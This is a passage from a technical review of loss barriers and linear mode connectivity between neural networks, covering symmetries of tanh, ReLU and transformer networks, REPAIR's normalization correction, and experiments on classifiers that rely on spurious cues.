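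Héctor Sussmann proved a theorem of this kind in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer, as Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, recounts. The theorem excludes reducible networks, which are those that meet at least one of these conditions:

- some neuron has an outgoing weight of zero;
- some neuron has an incoming weight of zero, so it only adds a constant;
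- two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its input);
- two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

In each case a network with fewer neurons could compute the same function. Two irreducible networks of the same width compute the same function if and only if reordering neurons and flipping signs can turn one into the other.

Reducible networks have infinitely many equivalent weight settings, and Farrugia-Roberts shows that paths made of straight segments connect them all. The basic move uses a blank neuron as spare room. Suppose that A is (1, 1), (0, 0) and B is (0, 0), (1, 1), both with tanh. Halfway along the direct path, both neurons are (1/2, 1/2), and the output is tanh(x/2) instead of tanh(x). A path with three segments avoids this:

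1. From (1, 1), (0, 0) to (1, 1), (1, 0). The blank neuron copies the other's incoming weight, which has no effect because its outgoing weight is zero.
2. From (1, 1), (1, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1). The outgoing weight moves across. The two neurons respond identically, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
3. From (1, 0), (1, 1) to (0, 0), (1, 1). The first neuron's incoming weight falls to zero, again without effect.

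The output stays tanh(x) along the whole path. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of seven straight segments can connect any two equivalent networks if at least half of the neurons are redundant. With fewer redundant neurons, a path may need more segments. Irreducible networks have no such paths, because their equivalent weight settings are isolated points.

Weights drawn at random are almost never exactly reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favour simple solutions with redundant neurons. How often trained networks come close to being reducible is an open question.

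### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and typical weights, reordering and rescaling are the complete list. Deeper networks can have more. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call the additional ones hidden symmetries and describe four ways in which they arise:

- A neuron may never activate, so small changes to its incoming weights do nothing.
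- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active on the same input, and then the weight between them has no effect.
- A later neuron may flatten out detail that earlier layers created.
- The signals that reach a layer may all lie in a flat subspace, so that some changes to the next neuron's weights make no difference on those signals.

Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, weight settings without hidden symmetries occupy a non-zero volume of weight space. To estimate how common such settings are, they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures. For each setting, they counted the independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. If this count reaches its theoretical maximum, the network probably has no hidden symmetries.

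| Layers of weights | Width and input size 5 | Width and input size 10 | Width and input size 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The percentages are the shares of networks that reached the maximum. Most deeper networks of this size thus seem to have hidden symmetries, at least before training. When Grigsby and colleagues held the input size at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the shares fell slightly.

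Many hidden symmetries do not create a barrier, because a barrier arises between two equivalent weight settings only if the weights between them compute a different function. For example, if all the incoming weights and the bias of a neuron in a later layer are negative in both networks, they are negative everywhere on the linear path, and the neuron stays inactive.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found cases of both kinds. They give a complete description of equivalent weights for typical networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. Equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling exist only in three situations:

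- some neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never activates;
- some neuron there has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it always activates and acts as a linear function;
- every neuron there has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and its other incoming weights and its bias are negative.

For networks with ten neurons in each hidden layer, their formulas imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of weight settings fall outside all three. This fits Grigsby and colleagues' experiments, where hidden symmetries became common as depth increased.

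In the third situation, one can shift the bias of the shared first-layer neuron and compensate in the biases of the second layer. This moves the weights along a straight line, so it causes no barrier. But if the second hidden layer has only one neuron, there is also a flip that jumps to a separate weight setting. A small pair with inputs x₁ and x₂ illustrates it:

A: relu(relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) − 1)

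B: relu(relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(−x₂) − 1)

The networks relu(relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) − 1) and relu(relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(−x₂) − 1) compute the same function. Both give relu(x₁ − x₂ − 1) when x₂ is positive and relu(x₁ − 1) otherwise. The network halfway between them computes a different function, relu(relu(x₁ − x₂/2) − 1), because the second hidden unit's input weights have opposite signs in the two networks and average to zero.

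| Input (x₁, x₂) | A and B | Halfway network |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −4) | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 1 |

If A's outputs are correct, the mean squared error on these three inputs rises from 0 at the endpoints to 2/3 at the midpoint.

No reordering or rescaling brings this barrier near zero. If A's neuron for x₂ is paired with B's neuron for −x₂, their incoming weights have opposite signs and pass through zero somewhere on the path. With the other pairing, the outgoing weights have opposite signs and pass through zero instead. Either way, at some point on the path only one first-layer neuron affects the output. The output can then only rise or only fall along a straight line through the input plane. Since (2, 0) lies midway between (0, −4) and (4, 4), its output can't exceed the larger of the outputs at those two inputs. The correct answers are 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends,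 so the mean squared error at that point on the path is at least 1/6.

This pair is therefore a counterexample to the necessity claim if alignment may use only reordering and rescaling. If alignment may also use the flip, B turns into A and the barrier disappears. If it may use every change that preserves the output, the claim is true by definition for networks with the same function, because B's weights can always be replaced with A's. The claim therefore has content only relative to a fixed list of symmetries. Lubana and colleagues refer to architectural symmetries, which the network's design enforces for all weights, and the flip is not one of these. However, their conjecture is about trained networks, and this pair was constructed algebraically.

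For the architectures they cover, Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time, without measuring a barrier, whether two typical weight settings compute the same function. The algorithm does not extend easily to deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that a network can have hidden equivalents even when no two consecutive layers have any on their own, so checking a network two layers at a time can miss them.

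### Does training produce rescaled copies?

Lubana and colleagues aligned their networks by permutation only, and they justify this by which solutions training can reach. Reordering a network's neurons before training, then running the same training, produces the original solution with its neurons reordered in the same way. Both starting points are equally likely under random initialization, so both solutions are equally likely too. But training reaches only a tiny fraction of the infinitely many rescaled copies, because weight decay, a standard training term that shrinks all weights, tends to balance the sizes of the weights in neighbouring layers. The other rescaled copies have to be constructed deliberately.

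The argument about permutations is sound, but it applies equally to sign flips. Negating a tanh neuron's weights before training gives an equally likely starting point and leads to the negated solution, and weight decay penalizes both solutions equally. As expected, sign flips lowered the barrier further in the transformer experiment. Omitting sign flips matters little for Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers, since networks of those types normally use ReLU.

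The argument about scale has good theoretical support. If training steps are very small and there is no weight decay, a² − b² stays constant for every ReLU neuron. This difference is 0 for (1, 1) and 99.99 for (10, 1/10), so training that starts from small weights can't end at (10, 1/10). *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) tested the corresponding prediction for whole layers on a three-layer network with 1,000 data points. The differences in squared size between layers stayed small, and the ratios approached 1. Weight decay also favors (1, 1) over (10, 1/10), because it penalizes a² + b², which is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. *PathProx* (2022) proves that at the best possible solution under weight decay, every ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size.

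Real training takes larger steps and stops before it reaches that solution. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived how the difference D between the squared sizes of two sets of weights changes during training:

D(t) = e^(−2λt)·D(0) + a term that accumulates differences in gradient size

Here λ is the strength of weight decay and t is the sum of the step sizes so far, which is larger with momentum. The accumulated term comes from the finite step size and can increase or decrease D. In VGG-16 networks without normalization, D fell steadily to zero only when weight decay was strong enough.

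The formula also shows that weight decay can act slowly. Lubana and colleagues trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images, with batches of 256, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 10⁻⁴, and a step size that fell from 0.1 to 0.001. In a network without normalization, these settings would leave roughly 18% of the initial difference, not counting the accumulated term.

To check for leftover imbalance, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained a 392-weight classifier of handwritten digits many times with weight decay. They then computed how to rescale each trained network to minimize its total squared weight. None of the networks had reached that minimum during training. Each therefore had equivalent rescaled copies with a lower weight-decay penalty, which contradicts the idea that training produces the balanced copy. But they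 did not measure barriers, so their result does not show that the remaining imbalance affects interpolation.

Imbalance may often not matter, because it causes a barrier only when it differs between the two networks. If matching neurons in A and B are both close to (3, 1/3), averaging them does no harm. Two independent runs of the same training recipe should have similar imbalances, and small mismatches have very little effect, so Lubana and colleagues' defence is plausible for such runs. It is weaker for networks that differ in initial scale, weight decay or length of training, since all three appear in the formula for D.

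The defence also does not cover split neurons. Rescaling the split network so that each neuron is balanced gives (0.707, 0.707) twice. Its total squared weight is 2, the same as for (1, 1), (0, 0), so weight decay penalises both equally. But the slope halfway between the two is 0.854, slightly worse than before balancing. Making the path flat requires giving B's first neuron weights of about 1.707 and 0.293, which are far from balanced. Alignment might therefore require an unbalanced network even if training never produced one.

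The best permutation results do not rule out such effects. In *Git Re-Basin*, narrow networks kept their barriers after permutation, so the paper describes permutation symmetries as "a necessary piece, though not a complete picture" and names scaling across layers as a topic for future work.

To test the effect of scale on a particular pair of ReLU networks, one can rescale each network to minimize its total squared weight, confirm that its outputs have not changed, reorder the neurons again and remeasure the barrier. Laurent and colleagues show that finding this rescaling is equivalent to a convex problem with a single solution, so standard software can solve it. A clear drop in the barrier means that scale was part of the cause. If the barrier remains, as it does for the split pair, the next step is to search over scales and permutations together for the lowest barrier.

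## High barriers from normalization and attention

Reordering, sign flips and rescaling act on individual neurons. Modern networks also contain normalization layers, which adjust the size of signals, and transformers contain attention layers, which multiply weight matrices together directly. Either can produce a high barrier between networks that work alike, and matching neurons one by one removes only part of it.

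### Stored statistics and variance collapse

Batch normalization keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size. During training, the layer subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. A channel is a neuron or, in image networks, a filter applied across the picture. At test time, the layer instead uses running averages of the mean and variance stored during training.

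These stored numbers are wrong for the averaged weights, which produce different signals from those in network A or network B. Suppose a channel has variance 1 in both networks. The stored variances also average to 1, but the averaged channel has a variance below 1 unless the two original channels always rise and fall together.

*REPAIR* calls this shrinkage variance collapse and derives its size. Let X₁ and X₂ be the channel's values in the two networks, each with variance 1, and let r be their correlation. In the first layer, the halfway network computes exactly (X₁ + X₂)/2, so

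Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (1 + 1 + 2r)/4 = (1 + r)/2

After alignment, matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so if each has variance 1, averaging their activations gives a variance of about 0.7. One can think of each neuron's activation as the sum of a part common to both networks, with variance 0.4, and a part unique to its own network, with variance 0.6. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and halves the variance of the unique part, which gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

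A batch normalization layer that still divides by the stored value passes the weakened signal on, and the next layer weakens it again. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, ten layers would leave less than 3%. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the measurements in *REPAIR* show the same trend. The variance fell almost to zero by the last layer of a 35-layer network for handwritten digits, and it fell more than tenfold in VGG and ResNet-50 networks. When the activations in the last layers hardly vary, the network can't distinguish between images, whatever its earlier layers detect.

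Layer normalization is less affected, probably because it recomputes its statistics from each input's signals, so signal losses do not build up. This would explain why *Git Re-Basin* reached a zero barrier with layer normalization, while an earlier, more flexible matching method left a 16-point barrier between standard ResNet-18 networks.

### Correcting the interpolated network

The remedy in *REPAIR* is to rescale and shift each channel of the interpolated network until it meets two targets:

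mean = (1 − t)·mean(X₁) + t·mean(X₂)

standard deviation = (1 − t)·std(X₁) + t·std(X₂)

A quick version computes the scaling factor from the endpoints alone. With r = 0.4, the factor at the halfway point is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. This factor is only approximate beyond the first layer, so the full version measures the interpolated network itself. It adds temporary batch normalization layers set to the two targets, runs about 5,000 training examples through the network, and then folds the resulting scales and shifts into the weights. It needs no labels or further training.

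| Aligned networks | Halfway accuracy before correction | Halfway accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the width, batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the width, layer normalization, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

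For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correction left a barrier of about 1.5 percentage points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it cut the barrier from 76 points to 20, and left 13 points when the network was twice as wide. In VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before the correction and was roughly constant afterwards, which is consistent with the compounding loss of variance having caused the growth.

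### Does a corrected path still test the claim?

The conjecture of Entezari and colleagues is about straight lines between networks. As *REPAIR* acknowledges, rescaling channels moves the network off the line. The corrected path is therefore a curve, and low-loss curves exist between almost any two trained networks.

However, this curve is more informative than one found by searching for low loss. The correction sets only two numbers per channel, without using the loss, and doesn't change the endpoints because they already meet the targets. It can restore the strength of a signal, but it can't switch the network to a new set of features.

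One can avoid most of the problem if the network has batch normalization after every convolution. The stored means and variances are measured from the signals rather than trained to lower the loss, so one can keep every trained weight on the linear path and remeasure the statistics at each point. This is equivalent to correcting only the outputs of the convolutions, which brought the halfway ResNet-50 to 53.2% on ImageNet. Also correcting the outputs of larger blocks, which does leave the line, added only 3.3 points.

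If recomputing the normalization statistics removes a barrier, the barrier was not evidence that the two networks use different mechanisms. Inferring a shared mechanism from a low barrier after this correction is riskier. That inference first requires checking that the barrier between two networks known to use different cues stays high after the same correction.

Two networks can compute different functions and still have a low-loss path between them after correction. In one *REPAIR* experiment, the first network was trained on 80% of the images from half of CIFAR-100's classes and 20% from the other half, and the second was trained with the proportions reversed. Each did better on the classes with more images in its training set. Many of the corrected interpolations between them still had a lower loss on the full test set than either network.

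### Rotating the residual stream

A transformer works on a list of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, using ordinary hidden neurons.

Without alignment, independently trained transformers have high barriers. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a substantial barrier between GPT-2 models even when both were trained with the same optimizer. The first attempts to align transformers used permutations, as earlier work on image networks had. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) reordered the neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) of independently trained BERT language models, which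 lowered the barriers but did not remove them.

Permutations are too small a set of changes for the residual stream. In most transformers, each layer first normalizes the stream, often with RMSNorm. For a row vector x with d entries and length ‖x‖,

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

Let O be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection. It preserves lengths, so ‖xO‖ = ‖x‖ and

RMSNorm(xO) = √d · xO/‖x‖ = RMSNorm(x)·O

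One can therefore multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by O and every matrix that reads from it by the transpose Oᵀ. Since OOᵀ is the identity, the output does not change. This does not work for ReLU neurons, because rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which ReLU changes to (0, 3), but applying ReLU first and then turning gives (−4, 3).

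A rotation can create a barrier even in a stream of only two numbers. Suppose that in network A, one matrix writes the stream, RMSNorm normalizes it, and a second matrix reads it. Network B is a copy of A with the stream rotated by an angle θ. If we average their weights, the second matrix's output is cos(θ/2) times the correct output. A rotation of 120 degrees therefore halves the output, and reordering the two numbers can't undo that rotation.

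Many transformers use layer normalization instead, which also subtracts the mean. This subtraction is a matrix multiplication, and folding the matrix and the learned scale into the neighbouring weights leaves plain RMSNorm. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, object that connecting two networks rewritten this way is only a variant of linear connectivity. They are right about the definition, but the rewriting does not change what either network computes, so any difference in behaviour between the endpoints remains.

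### Queries, keys, values and outputs

An attention head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. The score that decides how much token m draws on token n is

score = x_m · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · x_nᵀ

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q by W_Q·M and W_K by W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves this product unchanged. The same holds for the value and output matrices. If the matrices are single positive numbers, this is the rescaling that a ReLU neuron allows, and the product is again larger at the midpoint between the original and rescaled weights.

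Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* that feed-forward layers lack this freedom because an activation function sits between their two matrices. The paper uses only rotations for M, since a direct formula then gives the closest match. The full set of choices for M is much larger. In a head with 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 adjustable entries for the query-key product and another 4,096 for the value-output product.

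### Aligning two transformers

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* combines these symmetries in one procedure, which leaves network A fixed and transforms network B.

1. Find the rotation. Collect the weights that read from or write to the residual stream into a matrix R_A for network A and R_B for network B. Then choose the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes the squared difference between R_A and R_B·O. A standard matrix decomposition gives the exact answer.
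2. Match the feed-forward neurons. After applying the rotation, reorder B's neurons in each layer to match A's by their weights.
3. Match the attention heads. For every pairing of a head in A with a head in B, compare their query-key products and their value-output products, then choose the pairing with the smallest total difference. Comparing products avoids the ambiguity in the separate matrices.
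4. Repeat these steps until the match stops improving. In the image models, this took about five rounds.
5. Refine the match with the task loss, which the paper calls learned matching. Pick a random t between 0.4 and 0.6, interpolate, measure the loss on a batch of data, and adjust the rotation and the pairings to lower it. After each adjustment, replace them with the nearest valid rotation and permutations, so that B still computes its original function.

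The experiments used small Vision Transformers, which classify images, and two small GPT-2 models, all with six layers. One comparison used learned matching but permuted the residual stream instead of rotating it.

| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by neuron responses | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
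| Matching by weights (steps 1 to 4) | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The figures are loss barriers. Allowing rotations removed the barrier between the image classifiers entirely. With permutations alone, a barrier remained, and one might have concluded from it that the classifiers solved the task in different ways.

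Learned matching also needs a good starting point. When it started from the weight match, it reached a zero barrier on CIFAR-10 within one or two passes over the data, but without that start a barrier remained after 15 passes. Learned matching hardly changed the pairings of neurons and heads. Nearly all of the improvement came from modest corrections to the rotation, so even a nearly correct rotation can leave a clear barrier.

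### Larger pretrained models

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied a similar method to publicly available models. The networks in each pair had different training data. In the Vision Transformer pairs, one network had pretrained on a larger image collection, and in the Pythia language model pairs, one had trained on a version of the data without duplicates. Li and Shen added the invertible changes inside attention heads and, in their final method, transformed both networks instead of one.

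| Method | Vision Transformer (Base), ImageNet | Pythia-160M, WikiText | Pythia-1B, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.57 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Matching by weights | 6.50 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Earlier learned matching | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Improved learned matching, one network transformed | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Improved learned matching, both networks transformed | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

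Matching by weights had removed most of the barrier between the small image models, but it barely lowered the barrier here. When Li and Shen left the attention symmetries out of the final method, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.48 for the Vision Transformer and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M.

Li and Shen prove that a single transformation of one network can always reproduce the effect of transforming both, so transforming both adds no new symmetries. The barrier's drop from 1.05 to 0.82 therefore came entirely from a better search over the same possibilities, and a still better search might lower it further.

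The low barriers for Pythia understate how much the loss varies along the paths. For the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 13 at both endpoints, 9.7 and 9.8 a tenth of the way in from each end, and 15.7 in the middle. The ordinary barrier is only 0.18, but the convexity gap is at least 0.48. Li and Shen fitted the alignment to WikiText, which probably caused the dips by adapting the interpolated models to that text. The fitting could not adapt the endpoints because symmetries leave their functions unchanged.

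Interpolated models also performed worse than the originals on other tasks. On a set of science questions, an original Pythia-1B model scored 83.9%, the model interpolated after alignment scored 64.4%, and the one interpolated without alignment scored 35.5%. The method also did much worse on one pair of language models, OLMo-7B, where it reduced the barrier from 8.10 to 1.53. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) says that vision models seem easier to align than language models. The small models fit that pattern, but the results for Pythia and OLMo suggest that ease of alignment also depends on the particular pair.

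### How complete is the list of symmetries?

The list of symmetries is complete for a single attention layer. Earlier work showed that two attention layers with typical weights compute the same function only if reordering heads and applying invertible changes turns one into the other. Tran and colleagues extended this result to layers that encode the positions of tokens. Adding a fixed position vector to each token, as the original transformer did, does not change the symmetries. Rotary encodings, which are common in current language models, remove most of them.

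A rotary encoding places a matrix R between the query and key matrices, and R depends on the distance between the two tokens. The change M therefore cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance, which leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates. A 64-dimensional head then has 64 adjustable numbers for its query-key product instead of 4,096, while the value-output product still has all 4,096. This restriction may be why removing the query-key changes had no measurable effect on the barrier for Pythia-160M, which uses rotary encodings, but raised it for the Vision Transformer.

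Tran and colleagues tested how much these symmetries matter by replacing the first attention layer of a trained transformer with random weights, retraining only that layer several times, and interpolating between the results. Reordering the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Reordering the heads and aligning the matrices inside each one left only 7% to 12%.

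When Tran and colleagues retrained the entire model from new random weights, they found linear connections only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, the barriers remained. But their method matches weights without using the task loss, and Li and Shen found that this kind of matching barely helps with large pretrained models. The barriers may therefore remain because the method missed a better match. Tran and colleagues caution that nobody has a complete list of symmetries for a whole deep transformer, or a general way to certify that a match is the best possible.

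Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of layer, which contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each input and weights their outputs accordingly. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, under mild conditions, the gate has only two symmetries when it uses all experts at once. The layer's output stays the same if the experts are reordered together with their scores, or if the same amount is added to every score.

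The second symmetry never affects the barrier, because adding c to all of B's scores adds t·c to all scores at point t on the path, and the gate's output depends only on differences between scores. Alignment therefore needs to match only the order of the experts and then the neurons inside each one. In small image models on CIFAR-10, this alignment reduced the barrier to between about 4% and 11% of its original size. With a poor ordering of the experts, the barrier could be almost as high as with no alignment.

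In these experiments, Tran, Bui and colleagues inserted new expert layers into an already trained transformer and trained only those layers, so the models in each pair shared all their other weights. The results therefore do not show that independently trained mixture-of-experts models are connected. The shared weights also fix the orientation of the residual stream, which explains why permutations were enough.

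### Permutations and the necessity claim

Permutations are not the only source of such barriers, since allowing rotations reduced barriers of 0.45 and 0.53 between independently trained transformers to zero. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, some recent work has argued that permutations are the only source, which is a reasonable approximation for wide ReLU image networks after accounting for normalization statistics. Rotated solutions can't be dismissed as unreachable, as extremely rescaled ones can, because the argument that permuted solutions are equally likely also applies to rotations, at least with normally distributed starting weights and plain gradient descent.

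For transformers, a high barrier after permutation alone is therefore very weak evidence that two networks use different mechanisms. The zero barriers remove apparent counterexamples to the necessity claim, but they do not prove it, because the experiments did not separately establish that the networks shared a mechanism.

Better alignment may not remove every barrier. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers trained from different random seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. It reports that a rotation could match their internal signals, but that no symmetry in its search made the weights match as well, since different weights can produce the same signals. Mismatched weights do not always cause a barrier, but if they did here, networks could have closely matching signals and still be separated by one.

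Matching a transformer to a copy whose neurons have only been reordered is too easy a test of an alignment method. The test should also rotate the copy's residual stream and multiply its attention matrices by random invertible matrices that its position encoding allows. A method that passes may still fail on two separately trained networks, because an exact match between them may not exist.

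## Barriers that remain after alignment

A barrier that remains after alignment is evidence of different mechanisms only if networks that share a mechanism usually have smaller barriers. Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers to use different cues, and Juneja and colleagues studied text classifiers that had come to differ by chance. In both studies, barriers appeared mostly between networks that behaved differently. But a poor search for symmetries, narrow layers, weak weight decay and perhaps the choice of optimizer can also leave a barrier.

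### Classifiers trained with and without a cue

Lubana and colleagues trained some ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the class-dependent box, and others on the same images without boxes. They varied the share of training images that had a box. They did the same with the clothing dataset and a version of CIFAR-100 in which the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second.

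Let C be a network trained with boxes and N one trained without. They tested the linear path between C and N before and after reordering the neurons, and also a curve:

(1 − t)²C + 2t(1 − t)M + t²N

The researchers trained M, a third weight setting, to keep the loss low at random points along the curve. They aligned the networks by matching neurons layer by layer according to the neurons' responses to images without boxes. Using images with boxes made no noticeable difference in a small check.

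*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* easily found curves with no barrier, but the linear path had one, even after permutation. The curves had no barrier only on the kind of data used to fit them. When the box cue or the image was randomized, accuracy changed along the curve, so the curve passes through networks that use the cue to different degrees.

Networks with different mechanisms had barriers, which supports the sufficiency claim. This result does not test the necessity claim, which fails only if networks with the same mechanism also have barriers. Testing the necessity claim requires a control pair, such as two ResNet-18 networks trained without boxes from different random starts.

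Two networks that share a mechanism might well have a barrier after alignment too, since variance collapse left a large one between the permuted ResNet-18 networks in *REPAIR*. Lubana and colleagues do not mention correcting the signal statistics, so variance collapse may also have caused part of the barrier they found.

Lubana and colleagues did include control pairs in a much simpler experiment, which used artificial data and networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The data had a simple cue, which separates the two classes with a single threshold, and a complex cue, which alternates between the classes in five bands, so a network needs four thresholds to use it. They trained some networks with only the simple cue, some with only the complex cue, and some with both.

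The networks trained with both cues learned only the simple one. Randomizing the complex cue left their loss unchanged, but randomizing the simple cue raised it by about 19 times its original value. These networks were linearly connected to networks trained with the simple cue alone, even without reordering. After reordering, two networks that used the complex cue became connected, but a network that used the simple cue and one that used the complex cue stayed disconnected. In this experiment, a barrier after alignment distinguished different mechanisms from shared ones, as the theorem for this simplified setting would suggest. But the problem is much easier than classifying photographs, and 512 neurons is a generous width for it.

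### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

A second experiment on photographs included both connected and disconnected pairs. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, for 100 passes over images without boxes. They varied the initial learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and compared each network before and after fine-tuning.

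| Fine-tuning | Barrier on images with boxes, after permutation | Response to the counterfactual test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium learning rate | None | Similar before and after |
| Large learning rate | Present | The fine-tuned network ignores the box |
| Any learning rate, if every original training image had a box | Present | Different before and after |

In the last row, which is the most informative, a barrier appeared even with small steps. Lubana and colleagues explain that a network that has always seen a box learns nothing about the objects in the photographs, so it has to develop a new mechanism once the boxes disappear.

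The barrier that appears after fine-tuning with a large learning rate has another possible explanation. Large steps move the weights further, and more distant networks tend to have higher barriers whatever they have learned. Fine-tuning with the same learning rate on images that still have boxes could separate the two effects. The weights would move a long way, but the training data would not push the network to stop using the box. If a barrier still appeared after alignment, the learning rate would be enough to explain it. Lubana and colleagues do not report such a run.

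The experiment also implies that short, gentle fine-tuning on clean data may leave a network's reliance on a misleading cue intact.

### Forcing a barrier to appear

Lubana and colleagues then tried to change a network's mechanism by creating a barrier on purpose. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, starts from a network C that relies on the cue and trains new weights W to minimize the sum of three terms:

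- the usual loss on a small set of clean images;
- a barrier term, the average of |1 − L((1 − t)W + tC)| over random values of t, where L is the loss on images with the cue;
- an invariance term, which measures how far the network's internal signals for each class differ between images with and without the cue.

The barrier term is smallest when the loss along the path is 1. Without such a target, training could raise the loss indefinitely. The invariance term compares class averages in the second-to-last layer, so it does not need the same photograph with and without a box.

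For CIFAR-10, they trained C on 47,500 images and kept 2,500 clean ones for fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracies, averaged over three runs, for networks originally trained with boxes on 60% of their images. The last two rows leave out one term of the method.

| Method | No box | Box present | Box randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
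| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93.0% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| The same without the invariance term | 73.4% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 14.2% |

A network that does not use the box would have about the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last. Only the full method comes close to this pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still predicted the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time when the image showed a different class.

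On CIFAR-10, either added term removes most of the reliance on the box by itself. On the other two datasets, the barrier term matters more, as accuracy with a randomized image shows in the results of Lubana and colleagues:

| Method | CIFAR-100 with boxes | CIFAR-10 with clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 85.3% | 56.1% |
| Without the barrier term | 81.6% | 32.7% |
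| Without the invariance term | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Full method | 14.6% | 9.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the invariance term alone achieves almost nothing, and even the full method only partly succeeds. Its accuracy was 65.0% with the box and 42.7% without it. When 90% of the original images had boxes, the network still scored 46.0% with a randomized image.

Lubana and colleagues take these results as further support for their conjecture, since pushing a network behind a barrier changed its mechanism. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the barrier term also directly penalizes the new network for doing well on images with the cue. This happens at points close to W. The term samples t from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, so about 8% of the samples lie within a tenth of the path's length from W.

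This may explain why, without the invariance term, the network trained on the clothing dataset learned to go against the cue. Applying the same penalty only at W, with no path to C, could test whether the barrier matters. If that worked equally well, the experiment would be evidence about penalizing a cue, and the barrier would be a by-product.

### Text classifiers that differ by chance

Juneja and colleagues studied 100 classifiers that all started from BERT, a pretrained language model. Each was fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The training data contained the same cues in every run, and only its order and the starting weights of the new output layer differed.

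The classifiers reach similar accuracy on MNLI but differ on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both contain the same words. A classifier that relies on shared words gets such pairs wrong.

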